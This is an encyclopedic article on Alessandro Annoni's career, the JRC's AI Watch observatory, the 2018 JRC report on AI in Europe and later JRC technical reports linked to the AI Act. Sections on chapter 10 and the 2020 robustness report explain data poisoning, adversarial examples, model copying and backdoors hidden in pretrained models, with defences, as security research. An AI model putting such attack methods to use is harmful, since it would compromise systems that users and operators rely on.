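# Alessandro Annoni and the Joint Research Centre's early work on trustworthy AI

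## Annoni's career, the JRC and the launch of AI Watch

Alessandro Annoni is an Italian physicist and a former official of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). He headed the Digital Economy Unit of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, from 2016 until he retired in April 2020. His unit was responsible for AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring the development, uptake and impact of artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe, and he co-wrote the JRC's 2018 report *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*. He spent most of his career on geographic data and worked on AI only in his last few years at the Commission. He left before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

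### From satellite images to the digital economy

Annoni graduated in physics from the University of Milan. He managed companies in remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites and aircraft), geomatics (collecting and handling geographic data) and software. An older biography on IT World Canada dates his years in the private sector to 1979–1996.

Annoni joined the JRC in 1997. According to the International Society for Digital Earth's *Alessandro Annoni*, the fullest account of his career, he led its units for "Spatial Data Infrastructure" and "Digital Earth". Their largest task was INSPIRE, a 2007 directive that set general rules for a common infrastructure for sharing spatial data across Europe. Mapping agencies, environment ministries and geological surveys in different countries had long kept their data in incompatible forms. Annoni's units supported the directive's design and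 coordinated the technical side. This work has something in common with his later work on AI, since countries must agree on what they are recording before anyone can compare them.

In 2016 he moved to the Digital Economy Unit, which studied the technical, social and economic sides of an economy that runs on data. He also kept up his older field, serving from 2019 to 2025 as president of the International Society for Digital Earth, a learned society for research on Digital Earth, the idea of a shared digital representation of the planet. For about a year he held that post alongside his job at the JRC. The awards that the society lists for him, from the European Geosciences Union's Ian McHarg Medal in 2013 to its own fellowship in 2025, all come from the Earth sciences and the geospatial field, and none is for AI.

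### The JRC and the status of its reports

The JRC employs researchers to supply evidence for EU policy but does not set that policy. Another Commission department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), is responsible for drafting digital legislation.

JRC reports make the separation explicit in a disclaimer. *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) has the usual wording at the front: the scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission". So when JRC researchers define AI or warn about a risk, the views are their own, and they become policy only if the Commission adopts them in a document of its own. The Commission does this in its AI strategies, which are "communications". These set out what the Commission intends to do but, unlike laws, do not bind companies or citizens.

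### EU policy on AI from 2018 to 2024

On 25 April 2018 the European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), a strategy to raise investment in AI and its use across the economy, prepare for the social and economic changes AI would bring, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. That year the Commission also appointed a High-Level Expert Group of outsiders and asked the group to write ethics guidelines.

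The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) followed on 7 December. The Commission had prepared it with the member states, Norway and Switzerland over several months of meetings. It encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019 and repeated the April target of raising public and private investment in AI to EUR 20 billion a year over the next decade.

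In the plan, the Commission also explained "human-centric AI" as an approach that "places people at the centre of the development of AI". The phrase recurs in nearly everything the EU has since published on AI. This definition is loose, but in use the phrase means AI that serves people and respects their fundamental rights, with the technology as a tool and never the goal.

"Trustworthy AI" has a more exact meaning, which comes from the High-Level Expert Group. The group presented its Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary of the text, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Robust here covers the technology itself (it keeps working correctly under errors, unusual inputs or attack) and the social setting in which people use it. The experts then listed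 seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed decisions, and somebody supervises the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system is secure, accurate and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance.** Developers protect personal data and control the quality of the data and access to it.
- **Transparency.** People can trace and explain the system's decisions, and they know when they are dealing with a machine.
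- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** Developers consider future generations and other living beings.
- **Accountability.** Somebody is responsible for the outcomes, auditors can examine the algorithms and data, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

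The experts called these "requirements" but had no power to make them binding. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document that proposed a European approach to AI built on "excellence and trust". In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, whose articles set binding duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, approved the Act on 21 May 2024, according to the Joint Research Centre's timeline, and it entered into force that year. In recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the EU's legislators describe the seven points of 2019 as "non-binding ethical principles".

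The Joint Research Centre's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) calls the years from roughly 2018 to 2020 the "exploration phase" of EU policy on AI. Annoni's work on AI falls in this phase. He retired two months after the White Paper and a year before the proposal for the AI Act, so any influence he had on the law must have come through work his unit had already done or his colleagues carried on.

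### Why the Commission wanted an observatory

In its April 2018 strategy, the European Commission complained that many debates about AI rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions". It promised to monitor how widely companies were adopting AI, how the technology was changing industrial value chains, and developments in the labour market and the law. It would also benchmark what AI systems could do, to give policymakers a realistic picture.

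AI Watch was set up to fulfil that promise. The idea came from DG CONNECT, where Desruelle and colleagues credit Juha Heikkilä and Cecile Huet in particular. They write that Annoni "played a key role in the setup and launch". This is a line of thanks to a former boss and gives little idea of his daily work, but it does show that he built the service rather than came up with it.

The JRC began developing AI Watch with DG CONNECT in December 2018, and Annoni's unit was responsible for it within the JRC. The thirteen people who wrote the first activity report all came from that unit. Annoni was not one of them, and had left by the time it appeared. In 2019 the Commission added a steering group of representatives from the then 28 member states, which met twice that year. Its members gave guidance and checked information about their own countries, for example on national AI strategies.

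The Coordinated Plan tasked AI Watch with supporting the member states and the Commission, which were to agree during 2019 on common indicators for the uptake and development of AI and for the success of their strategies. The Commission added in a footnote to the plan's annex, *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), that AI Watch would supply analyses and develop "AI indexes addressing all dimensions relevant for policy making".

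This arrangement is in some tension with the "independent assessment" of AI's impacts and benefits that Desruelle and colleagues promised. AI Watch was a Commission service, it was helping to monitor a plan that the Commission had co-written, and its partner was the department in charge of digital policy. The JRC's disclaimer formally separates the findings from policy, but it doesn't address who chose the questions.

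### Annoni's talk at Ispra, November 2019

Eleven months into the work, on 8 November 2019, Annoni presented AI Watch at a JRC event on composite indicators and scoreboards in Ispra, the JRC's site in northern Italy. A composite indicator combines many measurements into one score, so he was speaking to people who knew how easily such scores go wrong. In the slides, Annoni (2019), in *AI Watch*, set out eight tasks:

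1. an overview of the AI "landscape", from research to market and society;
2. investments in AI;
3. the evolution of AI technology;
4. the uptake of AI across the economy, sector by sector;
5. European market shares in robotics;
6. the national initiatives of the member states;
7. the use and impact of AI in public services;
8. an AI index, with indicators relevant for policymaking.

This is a measurement programme. Six of the tasks concern the economy, technology or government activity, and none is specifically about ethics or safety, although trustworthy AI was by then the EU's slogan. The High-Level Expert Group was handling ethics, and other JRC researchers were studying how algorithms affect human behaviour in HUMAINT, a project closely related to AI Watch.

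Annoni then listed six difficulties. The first was the lack of a universal definition of AI, with "political sensitiveness" added in brackets. He did not explain the remark on the slide, but a likely reason is that the definition determines how many AI companies a country appears to have, and therefore its ranking. AI Watch responded by writing an operational definition designed for measurement.

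He also complained of "huge competition in measuring" from international, national and regional observatories. AI Watch responded partly by cooperating with some of them. It collected information on national strategies with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that was building its own AI observatory. The information appeared on both portals in February 2020. AI Watch also opened talks with the German government's observatory and with one at the Politecnico di Milano that had already surveyed AI uptake in Italy twice.

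Annoni also cited a "report tsunami" of about 400 reports a year, along with intense attention from politicians and the media. His last two points explain why so many reports did not help a monitoring service. Much of the information in circulation was anecdotal or not robust, for example on the effect of AI on jobs, and no official data fitted the purpose. Statistical offices had no suitable figures even for the spread of information and communication technology in general, and a survey on AI would come "maybe in 3 years".

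His own charts show the gap. They break down AI firms by size, age and field for 2018, but their figures on research collaboration between countries stop at 2016. He closed on a lighter note, asking whether a colleague of his had met Hiroshi Ishiguro, the Japanese roboticist who built an android copy of himself, or the copy.

### What the missing statistics meant in practice

The Commission had already based a spending target on a rough estimate. In its April 2018 strategy, it estimated that public and private research and development spending on AI in the EU had come to EUR 4–5 billion in 2017. According to a footnote, AI had made up around 13% of the Commission's own research budget for information and communication technologies since 2014, and the Commission assumed that governments and companies spent a similar share of their research money in that field on AI.

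Business made up most of the total, about EUR 4 billion. The estimate therefore depended largely on the assumption that companies divide their research money much as the Commission does. The Commission noted that McKinsey, a consultancy rather than a statistical office, had reached a consistent figure, which gives the estimate some support.

From this base, reaching EUR 20 billion a year meant a four- or fivefold increase. Annoni's unit later estimated AI investment in 2018 at EUR 7.0–8.4 billion, counting skills, data and software as well as research, which meant the same target required less than a threefold increase. Governments were supposed to use such figures to decide how much more to spend, but they could not have told from the two totals alone whether spending had jumped in a year or the Commission had changed what it counted, as it certainly had.

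Official figures on businesses' use of AI became available slightly sooner than Annoni had guessed. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, 7.7% of businesses used AI in 2021 and 20.0% in 2025. These figures measure adoption, so they address his complaint about uptake but not the question of investment.

### AI Watch since 2020

AI Watch outlasted its first head of unit, but its purpose and part of its name have since changed. In March 2026 the Joint Research Centre's *About AI Watch* page still had the old name at the top, with the subtitle "A hub for the JRC's scientific research on Artificial Intelligence". By 30 June the page's heading was "Scientific AI Hub", the name of a service the JRC had launched in 2025.

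The hub gathers research, tools and event information from different JRC teams on subjects including AI in healthcare, AI in public administration and the risks of AI. It has a particular duty to support the EU's 2025 strategy for AI in science, for which the Joint Research Centre evaluates AI models that scientists might use in their research. Its stated aims no longer include tracking the member states' progress under the Coordinated Plan, the job for which the Commission set up AI Watch. Some of the older work continues. The Joint Research Centre's November 2025 page *AI uptake* describes current monitoring of companies, investments and research networks that builds on AI Watch's methods.

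## The 2018 report "Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective"

Annoni co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* (2018) with nineteen other main contributors, including its editor, Massimo Craglia of the JRC. The recommended citation lists Craglia first and the others alphabetically, so Annoni comes second only because of his surname. Eighteen of the twenty were from the JRC, and the other two were Claudio Feijóo of the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and Ilkka Tuomi of Meaning Processing. The acknowledgements do not match people to chapters, so they don't show which passages Annoni wrote or how much of the argument was his.

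The Joint Research Centre's catalogue dates the report 3 December 2018, four days before the Coordinated Plan. The authors justified adding to the many AI reports published each year by arguing that most of the others came from industrial or national interests, and that an independent European view was missing.

### The argument

"Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective" identifies the USA, Europe and China as the world leaders in AI, with the USA ahead for now. It calls China's goal of leading by 2030 "ambitious but achievable". It defines the EU's task as finding an approach to AI that is "human-centred, ethical, secure, and true to our core values", rather than as winning a race.

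"Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective" argues that high legal standards are an asset. Its main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018. Many people had opposed the law while it was being prepared, but lawmakers outside Europe were now drawing on it. The report compares such rules to environmental standards, which Europeans benefit from and can build on. It also argues that people and companies will take up AI more readily if they know that it complies with the law and with ethical principles.

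Rules alone will not produce that trust. The authors also want civil society to debate which values AI should serve, public forums to turn those values into guidelines, and developers to build the guidelines into their systems so that the systems are "ethical by design".

The Joint Research Centre's *Launch of Flagship report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued more bluntly that Europe could choose "AI for society" over "AI for profit" and "AI for control", presumably meaning the American and Chinese models. It warned that Europe's values might end up in "the dustbin of history" if it got AI wrong. The authors cared about Europe's position in the AI race, and they spent a chapter measuring it.

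### How they counted Europe's share

"Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective" used a JRC method for mapping new technologies because official statistics were lacking. Its authors compiled a dictionary of AI keywords and searched for them in patents, conference proceedings, research projects and company descriptions drawn from more than 20 data sources. A "player" was any company, research centre or academic institution that had taken part in research and development, industrial production and marketing, or services specific to AI, whether as its main activity or a secondary one.

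The search found about 35,000 players for 2009–2018. Some 16,000 had taken part in R&D and 19,000 were purely industrial.

| Share of the world total | USA | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 28% | 25% | 23% |
| Players with some R&D activity | 13% | about 25% | 42% |
| Purely industrial players | 41% | about 25% | 7% |
| Papers at top AI conferences | 33% | 30% | well below the EU |
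| Start-ups | 45% | 27% | low |
| Firms with venture capital | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| Patent applicants | – | – | 57% |

The executive summary is less precise than the chapter it draws on. According to the summary, Europe has over 30% of AI papers in "top scientific journals", but the chapter counts conference papers. The summary also puts China's share of the world total in patents at almost 60%, but the chapter's figure of 57% is China's share of patent applicants, some of whom may have filed one patent and others hundreds. The venture capital figures likewise count the firms that received money, regardless of the amount.

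The main count also ignores size. A start-up with a single patent application counts as one player, just as a giant does. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent US$13.9 billion on R&D in 2017, but the 28% does not reflect that spending. "Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective" acknowledges another bias, against China, because its search covered only R&D documents in English.

The EU's second place also depended on the UK, which had a quarter of the EU's players, or just over 6% of the world's. Without the UK, which left the EU little more than a year after the report came out, the EU's share drops to about 19%, behind China.

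### Ethics and law

The ethics chapter (chapter 6) begins with the claim that technologies are not neutral tools, because the people and organisations that build them put their own norms and interests into them, and the technologies then shape how everyone else lives. The chapter covers autonomy, identity, dignity and privacy for individuals, and fairness, accountability, surveillance and democracy for society.

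Companies will probably never publish all their code, because intellectual property law protects it. They could still disclose which variables a system uses and the amount and type of its training data. Auditors would need the training data itself, and the chapter identifies lack of access to it as the main obstacle to public audits.

They also propose two new rights, both taken from earlier European documents. One is a right to meaningful human contact, so that a patient could refuse care from a robot. The other is a right to refuse to be profiled, tracked, measured, analysed, coached or manipulated.

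An earlier section of the report presents a difficulty for "ethics by design". Researchers have proposed many formal criteria of fairness, and according to the authors each harms one group of stakeholders and benefits another. Somebody must therefore choose a criterion before an engineer can build fairness in. This supports the authors' demand for public debate, but they do not explain who decides when the debate ends in disagreement.

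Chapter 7 is about how far existing law already covers AI. The GDPR requires data protection by design and privacy impact assessments. It also gives people a limited right to an explanation of automated decisions and, with exceptions, a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone. Some legal scholars doubted that the GDPR suited AI, because it ties personal data to a stated purpose, whereas AI systems can serve many purposes, including some that nobody foresaw when the data was collected.

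Liability was less settled. If a self-learning product injures someone, the manufacturer, programmer, data supplier or user may be at fault, and the victim may be unable to prove which. The EU's directive on defective products dated from 1985, and an expert group was due to report on it in mid-2019. For safety, the report suggests that regulators define acceptable levels of risk by probability and severity, and add measures such as human control where the remaining risk is too high.

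"Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective" does not call for a general law on AI. It states that binding law "may be needed in certain instances", but that institutions often prefer softer schemes to avoid stifling innovation.

### Attacks on learning systems

The cybersecurity chapter (chapter 10) is the most technical of the three. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, so a security team knows roughly where to look for flaws. In machine learning the programmer writes a procedure that derives the rules from data. The result is in effect a new algorithm that nobody wrote directly, and an attacker can interfere with it at several points:

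- **The training data.** In "data poisoning" the attacker slips false examples into the data from which the system learns. A spam filter that keeps learning from its users' reports, for instance, could come to accept junk mail if enough fake users marked it as legitimate. The danger is greatest in systems that retrain themselves while in use.
- **The input.** An "adversarial example" is an input that someone has designed so that a finished system will misclassify it. The attacker leaves the filter alone and words the message to get past it.
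- **The mathematics.** A learning system improves by reducing a score for its errors, called a loss function. If that function handles certain inputs badly, adversarial examples become easier to make. In an insecure system the attacker may also be able to steal the model's mathematical structure.

The report describes two defences. The first is to clean the training data before using it, usually with another AI system as a filter, but that filter then needs protection too. The second is to train the system on known adversarial examples, or change its mathematics to make it less sensitive to odd inputs, but this usually makes the system perform worse at its ordinary task.

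Security involves trade-offs, which the phrase "secure by design" somewhat obscures. Explainability also matters for security, because an operator who cannot tell why a system gave an output will struggle to trace an attack. JRC researchers later devoted a technical report to robustness and explainability.

### Regional pools of data

The report's most original proposal concerns data. Machine learning needs a lot of it. A human becomes a proficient driver in a few thousand kilometres, while an algorithm may need millions. Combining datasets also often reveals more than studying each alone. Both facts favour the companies that already hold the most data, few of which are European. But many people can use the same data without using it up, which is an argument for sharing it.

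In chapters 12 and 13, the report suggests that Europe's regions build shared pools of data around Digital Innovation Hubs, centres that help companies and public bodies get access to technology and expertise. Several hundred hubs existed in 2018, and the target was one for every region. In each hub, public authorities, local firms, colleges and civil society would pool their data and use it to train AI for local needs. Poorer regions would gain skills as well as software, which would help them cope with AI's effects on jobs.

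The authors do not work through an example of such a pool. Their closest real case is MobilityLabs, a platform on which Madrid's city council lets outside developers request transport data. It received 480 million requests a year, had 2,500 registered developers and had led to around 100 apps. Using the three phases that the authors set out, one can sketch how Madrid might have turned it into a pool:

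1. **Collection.** The council, bus operators and taxi firms agree on terms and contribute their records. Residents add their own journeys, since the GDPR lets people have their personal data transferred to a destination of their choice.
2. **Enhancement.** The hub and a local university put the records into one format and label them, marking for instance which delays came from roadworks and which from accidents. They publish their method so that others can check and reuse it.
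3. **Use.** A local firm trains a model to predict delays and offers it to operators and passengers. Their requests show where people want to go, and this information flows back into the pool.

The authors most wanted public bodies to copy the last step from internet companies. Google learns from every request to Google Maps, but a council learns very little if it only posts files on its website.

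The report itself contains evidence for several of the proposal's weak points. Common machine learning methods perform badly on small samples, and a region's data may well be a small sample. The authors propose that regions use compatible platforms and share algorithms and training data across Europe, which makes the pools less local. Companies may see no benefit in giving away valuable data. Bulgaria and Romania, which had some of the regions with the fewest people in science and technology jobs, still lacked hubs.

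### Ethics in place of law

Four months after the report, the High-Level Expert Group published its Ethics Guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the group's 52 members, criticised them in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. In extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he describes the guidelines as a compromise of which he is "not proud", but still the best in the world on the subject. He calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

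Metzinger mainly criticised industry. Times Higher Education quoted him as saying that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, which draws on interviews with him and other members of the group, concerns the group's failure to set "red lines", or uses of AI that nobody should be allowed to pursue.

Part of Metzinger's criticism also fits the JRC's report, although he was not writing about it. A company can take part in debate, guidelines and responsible design without giving anything up. In the legal chapter, the authors ask when automated decisions should be allowed at all, but leave the question open. However, they treat the GDPR, which is binding, as the foundation of the European approach, and insist that people harmed by AI need a way to obtain redress.

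The usual reply is that guidelines prepare the ground for law. cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief from a German think tank, calls the guidelines "a useful first step" that needs more concrete examples. The EU did later pass the AI Act, which partly supports this view, but it took five years. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group complained in 2020 that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it wrote the White Paper. The guidelines did not replace law in the end, but for those five years Europe had no general AI law to enforce their principles.

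In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger called the basic idea of the European approach exactly right. He said Europe had already lost to the USA and China in some areas of technology, but that ethically trustworthy products might set it apart. The JRC authors similarly claimed that high standards are an asset.

### The cost of regulation and Europe's position in 2025

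The opposite objection is that strict rules make Europe less competitive. Under the GDPR, for example, a company that holds personal data generally cannot reuse it for a new purpose unless it anonymises the data first. "Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective" acknowledges that this makes large combined databases harder to build. A rival under looser rules can train on more data. The fixed costs of compliance also burden small firms most.

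The authors reply that investors need legal certainty and that the public will not accept AI without safeguards. Their evidence that standards are an asset is thin, though. Foreign lawmakers did copy the GDPR, which shows that Europe influenced other countries' laws but not that European companies sold more because of it.

Seven years later, Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues (2025) made the same case in the JRC's *Generative AI Outlook Report*. They write that a commitment to trustworthy AI gives the EU "a competitive edge", but they do not quantify this edge in their discussion of Europe's competitive position. They add that a single AI Act for the whole EU helps to unify a fragmented market. This is a better reply to the objection, because a start-up would otherwise face many sets of national rules.

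The EU accounts for 7% of the world's generative AI activities, against 60% for China and 12% for the USA, according to the European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?*, a summary of the Outlook. The EU's share looks alarming beside the 2018 figure. The EU produces 21% of research papers, second in the world, but only 2% of patent filings.

The 25% and 7% figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a collapse. The first is the EU's share of organisations in all of AI over a decade, with Britain included. The second is its share of activities, such as papers, patents and investments, in one branch of AI, without Britain. Counting activities also favours high volume. By that count, the USA has a fifth of China's share, although the European Economic and Social Committee's *Generative AI and foundation models in the EU* (2025)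 describes "a significant US dominance" in the same field.

Both JRC reports describe a Europe that is stronger in research than in business. In 2018 the authors hoped that good research would "nurture a flourishing AI industry". In 2025 Abendroth Dias and colleagues described limited venture capital, a shortage of skilled people and a smaller market share than the USA or China. Foreign shareholders controlled 12% of the EU's generative AI players, and Americans owned about half of those.

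The evidence for the gap is much better than the evidence for any one cause of it, and it does not settle whether regulation is to blame. Scarce capital and a divided market would hold European companies back even under lighter rules. The European Economic and Social Committee asks for more investment and clearer regulation, which does not necessarily mean fewer rules.

### The forecast for general AI

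"Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective" mostly avoided predictions. It described both the theory and the evidence on jobs as inconclusive. It warned that "deep fakes", false video and audio made with AI, would probably become a problem in the very near future, which they did.

*Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* is more definite about general AI. It says that general AI "would involve the development of consciousness" and was many years away. It also reports a consensus among private-sector experts that nobody would achieve it for several decades, a claim taken from a 2016 US government report and not from a new survey.

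Leading researchers now expect artificial general intelligence far sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*, that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" version before 2028 at over 50%. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

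The difference is partly one of definition. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, a standard of performance that does not depend on consciousness. Even so, the consensus that the JRC authors relied on no longer exists.

The longer timescale affected the report's planning. The economics chapter discussed, only as a theoretical case, AI taking over all the work of producing new ideas and growth becoming explosive. The chapter on resilience proposed recording forecasts of job losses and later comparing them with the results. That is a sensible way to learn from a slow change, but it would be much less useful if AI overtook most experts within two years.

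## The JRC's technical reports and their relation to EU law

On 5 July 2019 the JRC held an internal workshop at Ispra for its researchers working on AI. Annoni gave one of the opening presentations, on a year of AI work across the JRC. The proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (Nativi, Anastasakis and colleagues, 2020), include fact sheets on two projects that became technical reports early in 2020: a definition of AI and a study of how attackers can fool AI systems. Annoni did not co-author either report. The definition belonged to AI Watch, and the study came from a unit other than his.

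### A definition for counting

Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues published the definition on 27 February 2020 in *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*. At least one of the report's six authors, Blagoj Delipetrev, came from Annoni's unit. They thank Annoni and four of his colleagues there for "useful suggestions and support during the whole process".

Samoili and colleagues first collected 55 documents from 1955 to 2019 that defined AI or divided it into fields. Of these, 29 came from governments and other institutions, 23 from researchers and three from market analysts. Most of the definitions compared machines with human intelligence, which is hard to define, so they described an ideal rather than something measurable. But the definitions repeatedly described AI systems as perceiving their environment, processing information, making decisions and pursuing goals. The High-Level Expert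 Group's 2019 definition covered all four features, so the team used it as their starting point.

They then divided AI into eight domains. Five are core domains (reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception), and three cut across them (integration and interaction, services, and ethics and philosophy). Each domain has its own keywords, which the authors found in several steps:

1. They searched the Scopus database for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 that mentioned "artificial intelligence", and identified 137 specialised journals that had published them.
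2. They gathered 25,600 articles from those journals, with 57,850 different keywords between them, and selected from the 300 most frequent keywords of each year.
3. They added common terms from companies' descriptions of their own business.
4. They ran a program that groups words by how they occur together on about 64,000 documents about research and industry, and added the main terms of the six topics it produced.
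5. Outside experts looked for gaps. Their review led to the addition of terms on AI ethics and on knowledge representation, which the earlier steps had largely missed.

Some of the resulting keywords, such as "deep learning" and "face recognition", are enough to mark an activity as AI. Others, such as "classification" and "industrial robot", count only alongside one of the stronger terms, because people also use them outside AI.

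Suppose a logistics company patents an industrial robot that sorts parcels, and the text mentions "industrial robot" and "classification". Neither term counts alone, so the JRC does not classify the patent as AI. If the company's lawyers add that the robot uses deep learning, the patent counts and the company becomes an AI "player" in the JRC's statistics, even though the robot may be the same. The statistics therefore depend on how patents are worded, and can miss a company that describes its method in unusual words.

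The list also goes out of date. Its keywords for natural language processing include "chatbot" and "machine translation" but not "language model", the technology behind most of today's best-known AI products. The JRC expected this sort of problem and planned regular updates.

### The legal definition

The Commission had to define AI to establish which systems the AI Act's obligations would apply to. Its April 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that used a technique listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans. The annex covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical, search and optimisation methods.

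Article 3(1) of the Act as adopted has no such list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments.

The wording of the parcel patent is irrelevant under this definition, because the Act covers systems that somebody sells or uses, not patents. The robot contains an AI system if it learned to sort from examples, but probably does not if engineers wrote every sorting rule by hand, because recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people.

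The JRC's definition of AI had no clear influence on the definition in either the proposal or the final text. The proposal's annex overlapped with the JRC's taxonomy, for example on knowledge representation and optimisation, but these are standard divisions of the field. The rest of the proposed definition closely followed one the OECD adopted in 2019, and the final text is close to the OECD's 2023 revision.

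The proposal clearly influenced the Joint Research Centre's work. In October 2021, the JRC's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* incorporated the proposal's legal definition of AI. The JRC kept the taxonomy and keywords because it still needed a practical way to decide which activities to count.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, used yet another definition for its survey of businesses, based on the simpler wording of the Commission's 2018 strategy. The official figures on businesses' use of AI and the JRC's counts of AI players therefore use different definitions of AI.

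### Monitoring governments

AI Watch also worked with the OECD to collect national AI strategies, and between 2020 and 2022 the JRC published three reports comparing them. Only ten member states, including the UK, had published a strategy by the June 2019 deadline, and five of those had done so before the Coordinated Plan existed. By mid-2023 Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none.

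*Artificial Intelligence in public services* (2020), by Gianluca Misuraca of Annoni's unit and Colin van Noordt, found growing interest among governments in using AI to design policy, manage their own offices and deal with citizens. In slides from about late 2020, Stefano Nativi, also of Annoni's unit, put the inventory of AI uses in public services at 230 cases from the 27 EU countries, Switzerland, Norway and the UK.

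That is fewer than eight cases per country on average. Such an inventory can show what governments are trying, but not how common AI is in public offices or whether it improves their work. Misuraca and van Noordt described their overview as preliminary. They hoped that AI "could radically improve" how the public sector operates, but had not shown that it did.

### The auditors' verdict

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, later examined how the Commission had used such information. Its *Le ambizioni dell'UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), the Italian edition of a special report on the EU's AI plans, reports that problems with data persisted throughout the plans despite AI Watch. The Commission had promised a regularly updated set of indicators, covering for instance investment, start-ups, jobs and patents, but never produced one. The JRC published a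 single AI index in 2022, but its mandate to supply methods and data covered only 2019–2021, so the Commission had no comparable data for 2022 and 2023.

The auditors also found that the Commission had made little use of the information it did have. A JRC comparison of national strategies showed that member states' priority sectors only partly matched the seven in the EU's 2021 plan. Neither the Commission nor its expert group of national officials acted on this. In 2023 the Commission stopped the monitoring, and the JRC published no report that year.

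In its published reply, the European Commission (2024) said that AI Watch had monitored the Coordinated Plan "from the beginning on", particularly the national strategies. It considered the member states' adoption of 23 strategies a success of the plan, even if some were late. In 2023 the Commission had begun developing a new monitoring framework with the OECD that would build on AI Watch's work and reduce the burden on national governments.

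The reply is fair about the early years, but the auditors' main complaint was about the period after 2021. Their criticism applies more to the Commission than to the JRC's researchers. The auditors themselves used AI Watch's estimates to show that the gap in AI investment between the EU and the USA more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, even though the EU exceeded its own target.

### How AI systems fail

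The second technical report, *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), appeared on 13 January 2020 and expanded the cybersecurity chapter of the 2018 report. Junklewitz and Sanchez had co-written the 2018 report with Annoni, but they worked in the JRC's Cyber and Digital Citizens' Security Unit, not in his unit.

The report distinguishes a system that performs badly in ordinary conditions from one that performs well but has hidden weaknesses. Its example of unreliability is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last seconds, the car's software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle. It detected that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

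Attackers can cause such errors deliberately. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph makes an image classifier mislabel a school bus with high confidence. Hamon and colleagues explain that keeping a model secret offers little protection against such adversarial examples, because an attacker can send the system carefully chosen inputs, use its answers to build an approximate copy and look for weaknesses in the copy. Inputs that fool one model often fool another.

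Data poisoning can be just as hard to notice, because harmless-looking data can gradually shift the boundary between a system's categories. Many developers also start from a model someone else trained, because training from scratch is expensive. That model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that its maker can trigger later.

Opaque models make both problems worse. The authors separate three kinds of transparency:

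- **Implementation:** people know what calculations the model performs.
- **Specifications:** people know what the model is for, and how and on what data its developers trained it.
- **Interpretability:** people understand why the model gives a particular output.

Publishing a model's code achieves only the first, and systems at the time generally lacked the third. One partial remedy is a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the decision. A student refused a scholarship with an average mark of 12.6 might learn that an average above 14 would have been enough. This helps the student but doesn't reveal how the whole system works. Many explanation methods are also statistical and can themselves be wrong.

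### Testing and certification

Hamon and colleagues wanted developers to test systems on data from other times and places, and on deliberately difficult cases. For image recognition, these could include pictures altered to show snow or fog.

A stricter method is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a certain property. For robustness, the property is that every input within a chosen distance of a known example receives the same output as that example. An antivirus developer could use this method to show that small changes to known malicious files would not make the system accept them. The proof covers only files close to those the developer already has, and in 2020 the method did not work for large neural networks.

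Since strict guarantees were out of reach, the report proposed a certification scheme that combined a risk assessment with extensive testing. The risk assessment would follow the model of the GDPR's data protection impact assessments but also cover systems that handle no personal data, such as machines that move through public spaces on their own. The report recommended that a human make the final decision in critical settings where no safe technical solution existed. It also raised the question of whether certificates should expire, because a system that keeps learning may come to behave quite differently after it passes the tests.

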